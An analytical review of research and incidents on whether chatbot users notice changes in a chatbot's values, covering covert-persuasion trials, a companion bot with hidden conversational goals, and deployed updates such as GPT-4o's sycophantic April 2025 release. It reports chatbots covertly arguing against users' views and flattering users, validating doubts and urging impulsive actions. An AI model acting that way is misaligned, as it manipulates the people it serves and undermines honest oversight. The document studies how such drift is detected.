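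People can also resist a chatbot that opposes their views without calling it biased. Wise and colleagues had 336 people discuss American defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one framed them to favour increases, and one was neutral. On average, the framing moved people's preferences in the intended direction, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Those people may have thought the chatbot was slanted, or they may just have disagreed with it.

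The direction of a change could therefore matter as much as its speed. Suppose 1,000 users are split evenly on a political question and report a slant at the rates in the social media experiment. If an update moves the chatbot towards one side, 50 of the 500 users who agree with it (10%) and 150 of the 500 who disagree (30%) will report a slant, for a total of 200. If the chatbot instead becomes more agreeable to everyone, each user sees a slant towards their own view, and only 100 report it. If 10% of users also report a slant when nothing has changed, the number of reports would be the same as in a month with no update.

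Correcting a chatbot's sycophancy could draw more complaints than the sycophancy did. When a company makes the chatbot more critical, every user finds that it has moved away from her position, and many may mistake the new answers for bias. A company that measured slant by complaints might then conclude that it should restore the sycophancy.

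## Studies that follow chatbot users for weeks

In a single session, people can judge a chatbot only as it is at that time. To learn whether daily users notice drift, researchers would have to change a chatbot while people were using it. An ideal experiment would give everyone the same chatbot and keep it unchanged for a few weeks, until they knew it well. The researchers would then randomly divide the users into three equal groups. The chatbot's values would change a little each day for the first group, change by the same total amount overnight for the second, and stay the same for the third. At the end, the researchers would ask everyone, in the same words, whether the chatbot had changed and how.

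The group whose chatbot stayed the same would show how often people report a change that didn't happen, a false-alarm rate that most experiments on slanted chatbots lack. The group whose chatbot changed overnight would show whether the change was large enough to notice at all. The difference between the share of people who noticed in that group and in the gradual group would measure the effect of slowness. The researchers could finish by showing everyone an early answer beside a late one. Anyone who saw the change immediately in this comparison, but had missed it during use, would have missed it only because they had no occasion to compare answers.

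Such an experiment may need many people. If 10% of the unchanged group and 30% of the gradual group report a change, about 60 people per group give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If only 16% of the gradual group report a change, the same as the café owner's rate when she compared each month with the last, the same 80% chance requires about 490 people per group. Four studies of repeated use each include part of this design, but none includes all of it.

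### Eight weeks of covert arguing

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), the largest and longest of the four studies, is a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but people in one of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

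Eight weeks of covert arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on its users.

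The covert effect is so small that its exact size is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise. Despite the uncertainty, the covert effect was clearly far smaller than the open one.

Kalla's summary of the trial covers how far opinions moved, but not whether anyone asked participants if they had noticed the arguing. How far people move is a poor guide to what they noticed. The open conversation had a plain purpose and moved opinion about ten times as far, which counts against the explanation that people saw through the covert chatbot and discounted its arguments. In Salvi and colleagues' study, covert persuasion changed what many book buyers chose while barely raising reports of bias.

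A more mundane explanation is that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Suppose the covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation on anyone who met them, but only one participant in eleven raised the subject. The average effect would then be 0.033, almost exactly the effect measured in the trial. It would be about the same if everyone raised the subject and met arguments a tenth as persuasive. Ten participants in eleven would have had nothing to detect in the first case, while everyone would have had something faint to detect in the second. The covert arguments may also have faded from memory, because some came weeks before the end of the trial, whereas the open conversation came last.

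The trial's chatbot argued against users' views, which should have made its slant easier to notice, because Jakesch and colleagues' writers were more likely to spot a slant they disagreed with. But the chatbot was slanted from the start, so participants had no earlier, even-handed version to compare it with. A trial of this size could still measure how often people detect a hidden slant in ordinary use. With about a thousand people per group, asking the covert and unmodified groups one question could reliably distinguish a 16% hit rate from a 10% false-alarm rate.

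### A month with "Day"

A much smaller study did change a chatbot partway through. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called "Day" and had 22 adults talk to it for an average of 26 days. Participants had about nine sessions each and spent 3.4 hours chatting, five times the required minimum. They knew that Day was an AI system that imitated a person, but not that its system prompt contained one of two strategies.

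Under the first strategy, Day stayed on a subject, asked probing follow-up questions and persisted when people tried to deflect it. Under the second, it followed the user's cues, changed topics at random and was prone to "get bored". Day used the probing strategy until 22 July 2025, the wandering one for the next month, and the probing one again from 22 August. Eighteen of the 22 participants talked to both versions, and eight of those went through both switches. People talked to Day about once every three days, so most would have had a gap of some days between versions.

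Day's change from probing to wandering was abrupt, but it resembles what GPT-4.1 did in Chu and colleagues' audit, where follow-up questions became rarer from week to week. It also fits the definition of value change fairly well, because the prompt changed what Day gave weight to in a conversation, and the change lasted a month.

Half the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of its questions. One felt pushed and wanted time to rest. Another grew frustrated that Day changed the subject every few answers. These people had noticed real features of the two strategies. But when Day's behaviour changed, participants struggled to separate programmed changes from their own theories about its character, and some attributed the difference to Day "having an off day". Yun and colleagues point out that such explanations hide the role of the provider, whose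 updates and experiments may be the real cause.

Sixteen of the 22 participants described Day as adjusting to their feedback. One thought it had learned that they did not want to go deeper, but later found out that the wandering version never went deeper with anyone. In the terms used for the café owner, these users managed the first task, perceiving a difference, but failed at the second, attributing it correctly. A user who believes she taught her assistant to stop asking questions has no reason to report the change to its maker.

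Their explanation was partly right, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Before every session, a second model reread the person's whole chat history and wrote an updated profile, a list of memories and a set of goals for the conversation. So Day did adapt to each user, but it also switched strategies for reasons unrelated to the user. One participant, whose Day kept the probing strategy throughout, felt that it had eventually worked out how to be a friend. This participant may have wrongly perceived a change of strategy, or correctly noticed that the profile had improved.

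#### What the reveal changed

Each participant then had a 40-minute interview. Before the interviewer disclosed anything, they spent the first 20 minutes scrolling through their own conversations and marking anything surprising, confusing or typical. Next they read excerpts from other people's chats. Finally, the interviewer showed them Day's memories, tactics and goals, and its profile of them.

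All 22 participants saw their past conversations differently after this. One, from machine learning, had earlier been suspicious enough to try to expose Day's programming by catching it in mistakes about the current year. That tested Day's knowledge rather than its aims, and he said he'd had "no clue" that it had conversational goals. Another participant decided that Day had been the "mastermind" of their conversations.

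Eleven participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, and three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to try to influence it. Yet 16 still credited Day with responding to them. In response to the disclosure, 12 people wanted controls, such as a way to stop Day digging on days when they were tired. One participant compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. Another preferred not to know, because knowing would make him keep looking for "hooks" in the conversation.

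Participants could describe the strategies precisely once they knew about them. One said that the probing version didn't know when to stop, while the other version sometimes didn't go deep enough. This fits the laboratory finding that people do much better when they know what to look for, but hindsight could also explain it. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot had a hidden strategy can probably find signs of one in any transcript. The interviewers could have tested for this by telling the four people who never experienced a switch that one had occurred, and counting how many recalled it.

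The study by Yun and colleagues is weak evidence about how often users notice a change. It was designed to study how people experience control in conversation, not to measure detection, and the paper does not report how many of the 18 participants noticed a switch before the interview. The participants were also mostly young and educated, and came through personal networks. The study is better evidence about how users explain a change they notice, because the participants who misattributed changes had full transcripts in front of them and a researcher inviting them to point out anything odd.

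### Fewer questions, familiar ratings

The GPT-4.1 conversations offer a rare chance to compare a chatbot's drift with its users' ratings. They came from the second part of *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, then had 110 of them hold the weekly conversations with Study Bot, a new, generic chatbot. After each conversation, participants rated Study Bot on questionnaires like those they had completed about their own companions.

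At first, people saw Study Bot differently from the companions they had chosen. The gap shrank quickly, and from the third week their views of Study Bot began to converge on their views of their own companions. Hwang and colleagues also found that people's views of their own companions strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot.

Over the same four weeks, the model came to ask fewer follow-up questions when people described distress. In Chu and colleagues' breakdown of the replies that became more common when the distress was internal, boundary-setting made up 55% of the increase and referrals elsewhere made up 37%. So as Study Bot came to seem more like a familiar companion, it increasingly limited conversations about distress or referred people elsewhere.

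This contrast does not prove that users missed the change. The questionnaires covered topics such as the chatbot's apparent intelligence, the user's sense of connection and the strength of the bond. A user could have noticed that the chatbot was asking fewer questions and still felt connected. The drop was also small enough that many users may have had little to notice, and those who never discussed distress would not have encountered the steepest part of it. The average ratings also combine users whose Study Bot changed a lot with users whose Study Bot hardly changed. A better test would compare each user's weekly ratings with the replies that user received, to see whether ratings fell where the questions disappeared.

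The carry-over suggests another reason for caution. If someone's view of a new chatbot depends heavily on the one they already use, their ratings of the new chatbot partly reflect the old one. The café owner could switch to a blunter assistant and, within a few weeks, rate it much as she had rated the flattering one. Her ratings would be stable because of her habits of judgement, even though the two assistants behaved differently.

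### Ratings that rise by themselves

A chatbot's ratings can also improve when it has learned nothing about the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Five days is short for a study of drift, but the trial had a proper control group. One version of the chatbot kept nothing from earlier sessions. A second received summaries of all previous conversations. A third received the same personal profile every day, which another model had written from a long survey the participant completed beforehand.

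Perceived closeness, competence and usefulness rose in all three groups at statistically indistinguishable rates. The table gives the trend for people whose chatbot remembered nothing. The last column extends the daily trend over the four intervals from the first session to the fifth.

| Rating | Change per session, in points | Change from first to fifth session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | +0.15 | +0.60 |
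| Competence | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Willingness to follow advice | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Appropriateness of answers | −0.001 | 0.00 |

The reported results do not include a rating of trust. Willingness to follow the chatbot's advice comes closest, and it rose too.

These trends make it harder to detect a decline from user ratings. The forgetful chatbot couldn't have become more competent by getting to know people, yet its competence ratings rose by 0.14 points a session. If a chatbot had deteriorated enough to lose 0.14 points a session, its score would have stayed level and its maker would have seen nothing wrong. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, visitors became harsher towards models that had not changed. People seem to rate one adviser more generously as they get used to it over several days, but seem to become stricter after months of experience with many models.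 Part of the rise in the trial may also come from the conversations, since each day brought a new topic.

Ratings of how appropriate the answers were did not rise as people kept using the chatbot. Appropriateness is therefore a more promising question for monitoring, especially since it is closer to a judgement of values. But monitoring also requires ratings that fall when a chatbot becomes less appropriate. Nobody in the trial used such a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the ratings would have fallen.

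#### A gradual change that people could report

The three groups in Akbulut and colleagues' study resemble the ideal experiment with personalisation in place of values, although the researchers did not set out to test whether people notice change. The chatbot with summaries had no information about its user on the first day and four conversations to draw on by the fifth. The chatbot with the survey profile had all its information from the start, and the one without memory never gained any.

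After the last session, participants rated how well the chatbot seemed to know them and how far it tailored its answers to them. Both personalised versions scored clearly higher than the forgetful one, by 0.67 standard deviations for the gradual version, which used accumulating summaries, and 0.79 for the immediate version, which used a survey profile. The difference between the two personalised versions could be due to chance. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these figures can be treated as d′ values, equivalent to detecting personalisation 27% to 31% of the time at a 10% false-alarm rate.

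So people could recognise a quality that had built up over several days about as well as one that had been there throughout. This is encouraging, but unlike most daily users, participants were told which quality to judge. The question was also about how personal the chatbot was, not whether it had become more personal, so participants could have answered from the latest conversation alone.

General ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose no faster for people whose chatbot learned about them than for people whose chatbot forgot them overnight. A company that tracked only those three scores would not have detected any difference between the three chatbots. Because general impressions can stay the same across chatbots that behave differently, this result weakens any inference from the Study Bot ratings and is another reason to ask users about specific behaviour.

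People's behavior sometimes changed in ways their answers did not reflect. Personal disclosures in their messages rose by 0.156 per session with the forgetful chatbot, and by a further 0.096 with the one that had summaries, yet the two groups described their conversations as similarly deep and intimate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have shared more without perceiving the conversations as more intimate. The students in the dot experiment likewise adapted to a rotation that most of them never reported. However, the number of disclosures is not a direct measure of intimacy, and the disclosure analysis was exploratory.

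Participants also seem to have got used to personalisation they at first resisted. After the first session, those with either personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice than those with the forgetful version, by 0.34 points with summaries and 0.39 with the survey profile. For the survey profile, the estimated gap roughly halved by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues think that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive, and that this feeling may fade with repeated use. The summaries version had no earlier sessions to draw on during the first day, so its initial gap probably reflects the instructions to personalise rather than knowledge of the user. The survey group's recovery was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the analysis did not correct for the many outcomes tested.

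If the recovery is real, a company that asked users about an intrusive new feature on the first day would hear more resistance than one that waited until the fifth. By then users might have accepted the feature or stopped reacting to it.

### Dropout, novelty and repeated questions

Some participants drop out of long studies, and those who leave may be the ones who noticed a change. Hwang and colleagues retained 76.36% of their 110 participants, or 84 people. Suppose 33 of the 110 had noticed a change, and half of them left in annoyance, along with about 10 of those who had not noticed. Only about 20% of the remaining 84 would have noticed a change, compared with 30% of the original group. Nothing suggests that this happened, but enough people left to make it possible.

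Dropout is less of a problem in the personalisation trial. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 9.75% did not finish all five, and the rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The analysis covered only people who completed every session, so the rising ratings cannot be due to dissatisfied participants leaving partway, though those who stayed may have been more contented than the group that began. Participants earned $20 an hour plus a bonus for finishing, which would keep some people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. A paying customer who dislikes an update can go elsewhere, and the company then does not hear the complaint.

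The novelty effect, a reaction to something new that fades as it becomes familiar, is a problem for all of the shorter studies. Half of the people who talked to Day tried to test its abilities, and Yun and colleagues caution that they captured only the early stage of a relationship. Study Bot's users began to see it as they saw their own companions only in the third week, and the trial at Google DeepMind ended before that point. If researchers had changed Study Bot's values in the second week, they could not easily have separated a reaction to the change from users getting used to the chatbot. An experiment on drift should therefore probably leave the chatbot's values unchanged for at least the first three weeks, and eight weeks in total seems like a minimum.

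Repeated questionnaires can make a change easier or harder to detect. Someone who must rate a chatbot after each conversation watches it more closely than the café owner does, and can infer from a question about its competence that its competence might vary. But a person who fills in the same scales every week may also remember last week's answers and repeat them, which would hide a change. Repetition could also have contributed to the convergence in the companionship study, because participants had already rated their own companions on similar scales and may have settled into the same pattern of answers.

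Answering the surveys may also have changed what participants considered acceptable. After five days, participants in the personalisation trial rated it more acceptable to seek care or friendship from a chatbot (by about 0.45 points each) and to share intimate information with one (by 0.74 points). Such a shift would matter for monitoring, because users might judge a chatbot that became more intimate by these standards. But every participant both talked to a chatbot and answered questions about talking to chatbots, so without a group that only answered the questions, nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the conversations.

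Being studied also affects the conversations. One of Day's users felt obliged to reveal more about herself because the research concerned values, and another withheld personal matters because researchers might read them. Both would have told the chatbot different things in private, and it would have behaved differently in response. Kalla's design reduces this problem by letting the subject arise naturally over eight weeks. An experiment on drift could do the same and ask users about change only at the end. A second, randomly chosen group could answer the same questions every week, to show how much being asked affects the results.

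## What users of deployed chatbots noticed after updates

Companies often change chatbots that people use every day, but they rarely ask every user the same question afterwards. Most evidence of what users noticed comes from posts and reviews that some users chose to write, and from companies' accounts of updates that went wrong.

### Two updates that users mourned

The companion app Replika used to let paying subscribers flirt and role-play sexually with their chatbots. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Chatbots that had previously engaged in it replied "let's change the subject". In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, which reportedly made the chatbot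 colder and less sycophantic. Both updates count as value changes because they altered what the chatbots refused or prioritized.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Of the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

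These are percentages of posts, not of people. Someone who hates an update may post ten times, and people who notice nothing have no reason to post. The size of the reaction also depends on how it is measured. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on Replika alone, analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts grew sixfold, from 23 to 141 a day, but total posts also rose, from 93 to 374 a day, so the negative share grew by only about half, from 25% to 38%. The starting share of 25% is nearly twice the 13% in the later paper, so the size of the rise also depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

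The earlier paper made two comparisons that most such studies lack. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point between the same dates in 2022. It also fell by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023. Replika's users evidently did not respond to every update with complaints, so the February reaction is less likely to have been a false alarm. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. Sixty linked the sadness to a change in the writer's Replika, and 40 to its total loss.

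De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so the 3,784 people who posted were only about 0.15% of them. The rest may have noticed the change and not posted about it, or may never have asked for roleplay.

#### "Someone else"

Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas and colleagues call this perceived identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. They build on research which found that changes in morality or personality disrupted a person's perceived identity more than changes in memories or desires did. If people judge chatbots the same way, a change in values should strike them as more serious than most other changes.

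Researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before, and others that it had turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Mourning for the original companion averaged 8 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 51 in the second. In another experiment, with 302 users, even an improvement raised ratings of identity loss. These averaged 18 when nothing had changed, 46 when the companion had become better at understanding language, and 57 when it could also love hundreds of other users at once.

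Participants read a description of each change, so these experiments measure how people react to a change they know about, not whether they would notice it on their own. A companion chatbot that turned cold over six months might never seem like a different companion, because each day it would closely resemble how it was the day before.

The GPT-5 complaints have a similar weakness as evidence of detection. OpenAI had advertised the new model in advance and released it under a new name. It did remove the older models without warning, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Users did describe real differences. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, quotes one who had expected a cheerful little paragraph and instead got "literally one sentence". But nobody can tell how many would have noticed if OpenAI had kept the old name and said nothing.

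The protest led OpenAI to promise, by the Sunday after the launch, that it would bring GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, whose members grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend. OpenAI restored it as an option and scheduled its final shutdown for February 2026. Replika had also relented in March 2023, when it let people who had joined before that February return to their original companions.

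### Ratings and opinions across many releases

Researchers studied Replika and GPT-5 because of the outcry over their updates. Studying every release of a product avoids this selection bias. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) attempted this for Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented or famous characters. It matched 210,840 Google Play reviews from May 2023 to September 2025 to the version of the app that was current when each was written. About a quarter of the reviews gave one or two stars.

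Average ratings rose and fell from version to version with no steady trend, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Munira and Manikonda called a version a "shock" if its average differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. The typical difference between neighbouring versions was also about 0.3 stars, so ordinary variation often counted as a shock. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars, which is plausible when many people give either one star or five. Two versions with 50 reviews each would then differ by more than 0.3 stars about 35% of the time, even if nobody's opinion of the app had changed.

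The wording of the reviews is more informative. Common phrases included "bring back old C.AI" and "worse every update", which shows that many reviewers were comparing the app with an earlier version they remembered. Their complaints about stricter filters, repetitive answers and poor memory could reflect a change in what the chatbot favours or refuses, but those about adverts and trouble logging in could not. An app update may also leave the model unchanged, and a company can replace the model without updating the app.

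Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, covered more companies. They gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025 and used a language model to classify the attitude of posts that mentioned only one chatbot. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. Complaints about forced upgrades, removed features and declining performance all increased. Many of these complaints became less common after GPT-5.1, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues saw more relief than enthusiasm in the response to the new model.

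Negative posts about a chatbot can surge even when users have not noticed a change in it. The largest surge in the study, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. Posts about DeepSeek grew from 119 to 2,253, and much of the anger came from new users who got error messages and could not get in, and who had no earlier behaviour to compare R1 with.

In a rare example of slow change in the same data, posts about OpenAI's models became steadily more negative and less positive over the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Users may have been noticing a real decline, since OpenAI did change GPT-4 in that period. They may also have become harder to please, as visitors to Chatbot Arena did over much of the same period, or different people may have joined the forums. The posts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Rising standards can't fully explain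 the trends for every chatbot, though, because the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025.

### "No major changes"

In June 2024, many Character.AI users reported within days of each other that their characters had changed. One user told 404 Media (*No Bot is Themselves Anymore*) that from about 22 June the characters got stuck in loops and remembered only the last message or two. She had been choosing between several versions of the same video-game character, each with its own personality, and now found them interchangeable. Others complained of curt replies or a filter that interrupted nonsexual conversations.

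The company said it had made no "major changes" and did not know why some users were having this experience. It added that it was always testing small adjustments to features, and that some people might have used a test version that behaved differently.

That answer doesn't settle the case. One user considered the most obvious alternative, that their own messages had changed, and wrote that the length, style and effort of those messages were the same as before. On the other hand, the woman who dated the change to 22 June also said that the weeks before it had been some of her best on the app, and ordinary answers can feel like a decline after an unusually good run. Chance could easily produce a good run for one person, but it is a weaker explanation when many people report a decline at once, unless they were reinterpreting their own experience after reading one another's posts.

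Character.AI was able to check whether complaints reflected a real change, because a company that tests an adjustment on some of its users knows which accounts received it. If complaints were more common among those accounts than among the rest, users had detected a real difference. The complaint rate among the rest would give the false-alarm rate, which outside researchers can rarely obtain.

### The flattering update of April 2025

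OpenAI has described one episode in enough detail to compare what its tests showed with what its users and experts noticed. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes gave too little information. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

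Users reacted within a weekend, and by Sunday their feedback and OpenAI's internal data had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed several checks before release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they used it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

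OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against the vague unease of a few specialists. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The specialists had noticed a difference but had not identified it, much as some participants in the companion study could tell that "Day" had changed but not how.

The favourable user test and the public complaints are compatible. Suppose most people mildly prefer the flattering version, and one in 10,000 dislikes it enough to protest in public. A test with 10,000 users would show a clear preference and about one protest. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the same rate among them would produce 50,000 protests. Because an outcry that large could come from a tiny minority, it shows that some users noticed but is little evidence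 of what a typical user noticed.

The user test also failed to measure sycophancy directly. People can rate sycophancy well when a researcher names it, but a thumbs-up records only whether they liked an answer. OpenAI had used those ratings as an additional reward signal when training the new version. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Users therefore probably helped cause the change that other users, or perhaps the same ones, later reported. A company that wants customers to monitor its chatbot has to record whether they think it is behaving well separately from whether they like its answers.

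The complaints are still good evidence that users can notice a value change without an announcement or a new name. They are more striking because the change favoured each user, and people are slower to see bias in their own favour. The size and speed of the change must have made it easier to notice. The chatbot gave its usual answers on Wednesday and was praising people extravagantly by the weekend.

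OpenAI does not say whether GPT-4o had been growing more sycophantic before the update it rolled back. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while", and the company counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If sycophancy had been rising over that time, users may have accepted several small increases before rejecting a large one, and the rollback would have left the small ones in place.

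### Complaints that internal tests could not confirm

In the summer of 2025, users of Claude noticed faults that Anthropic's own tests did not show. The faults affected quality, not values, but the case shows how a company handles user reports that its measurements contradict. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) dates the first complaints to early August and says that the company could not easily distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

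The notes that snowan published as *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* describe three separate bugs. The first, from 5 August, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to the notes. If the errors had been spread evenly, someone who sent 20 requests a day would have had about a 15% chance of being affected on any given day, and would probably have blamed bad luck. But the routing tended to send the same people back to the wrong servers, so a few users got bad answers repeatedly while most got none, and each group had good reason to doubt the other's reports.

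Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and a routine change on 29 August made the first one worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different types of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

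Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic thanks users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

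Users can report a bug more easily than a change in a chatbot's values. One of the faults put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which a user can copy into a complaint and an engineer can recognise at once. The café owner could send Anthropic or OpenAI the answer in which the chatbot approved her second shop, but nothing in it would look broken, because her evidence would be how it differed from an answer in January.

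The bugs also make the research on Reddit opinion harder to interpret. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that negative posts rose by 6.4 points after the release of Claude 4.1, the only unfavourable shift among the Claude releases they studied. Anthropic released that model on 5 August 2025, the day the first bug began. Some of the negative posts may have been reactions to faults in how Anthropic was running an older model.

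A similar disagreement arose in 2026 over Anthropic's coding product. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. When users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction four days after adding it. If the company had treated its first tests as the truth, it would have counted correct user reports as false alarms.

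### Looking for complaints about nothing

The closest documented case to a widespread false alarm involves Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In the weeks around the launch of a new Codex model on 15 September 2025, a growing number of users said publicly that Codex was getting worse, although neither the Codex team's own use nor its main statistics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers then spent a week testing every explanation they could think of.

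They found several small faults, but no large one that would account for a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of two months of prompt changes showed no loss of quality.

Part of the change came from the users, who were making their set-ups more complex by connecting Codex to more outside tools. A growing share of sessions also became so long that the program had to condense the earlier exchanges, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell each time this happened. A programmer whose sessions had grown longer could therefore have had worse results from the same model. Like the café owner whose approvals rise because her plans have improved, the programmer could mistake a change in their own use for a change in the model.

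Complaints about speed came closest to being false. Users said tasks were taking much longer, but the team's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the sessions users submitted, however, the model kept retrying a task and allowing more time for each attempt, so those users may well have waited longer. The investigation shows that it is hard to prove a complaint is a false alarm, since a deployed chatbot is almost always changing in some way and engineers who search for a week will usually find something.

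Other people's complaints can also shape what a user thinks she has noticed. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one programmer described reading such posts for months. The posts seemed to match the programmer's own experience, but the effects had not been clear enough for the programmer to give a single example. The programmer may have noticed a faint change that the posts helped describe, or may have read the posts' complaints into ordinary variation. A company that counts the original complaint and the programmer's agreement as independent reports will overestimate its evidence.

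An offer to undo a change may suggest to users that one has occurred. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who imagined an update that left their companion unchanged also read that they could return to the earlier version. Their average mourning score was 16, compared with 8 for those without the offer. The researchers think the offer may have made people wonder about a hidden difference. Both scores are low, and the update was imaginary, but a company that announces a rollback option should expect some users to report changes even though their chatbot has not changed.

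### Hits, possible misses and false alarms

The table sorts these cases and some changes that researchers found by testing chatbots directly. A change counts as a "hit" if some users reported it, even if most did not.

| Case | Did the chatbot change? | What users reported | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Yes, abruptly and without notice | Refusals, rejection, a lost companion | Hit |
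| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, within two days and unannounced | Flattery | Hit |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes, abruptly and under a new name | Coldness, short answers | Hit, with a strong cue |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Yes, in a varying share of requests | Worse answers | Hit, but on quality |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Slightly, while use became more demanding | A broad decline, slowness | Part hit, part false alarm |
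| Character.AI, June 2024 | Unknown, with tests running | Altered personalities, poor memory | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models, 2023 to 2024 | Yes, but the effect on opinion is unknown | Slowly growing discontent | Unclear |
| Earlier personality updates to GPT-4o | Yes | No outcry in OpenAI's account | Possible miss |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refusals, August to September 2025 | Yes, on Israel and on medication abortion | Researchers found these by testing | Possible miss |
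| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | Yes, towards neutral verdicts for about a week | A researcher found this by testing | Possible miss |

None of these cases gives a hit rate or a d′. When some users noticed a change, nobody knows how many others encountered it without noticing. Users may also have noticed the changes they seem to have missed. They may have complained about the refusals somewhere researchers did not look, or noticed GPT-4o's earlier updates and liked them.

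The value changes that users clearly noticed all happened within a few days and were easy to see in the chatbot's replies, as refusals, compliments or curtness. The table contains no confirmed case of users noticing a value change that built up over months. The only candidate is the slow growth of discontent with OpenAI's models, and users' rising standards could explain it equally well.

The people who complained are also unusual. De Freitas told Boles that he expects Reddit users to react more extremely than the average person, though he thinks the design of the apps would affect average users too. People who post about chatbots probably use them more, know more about updates and read more of other people's complaints. This may make them better than most users at detecting a change, but also more likely to report one that has not happened. Chatbots may have written some of the posts, and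 Rahimzadeh and colleagues could not identify which ones.

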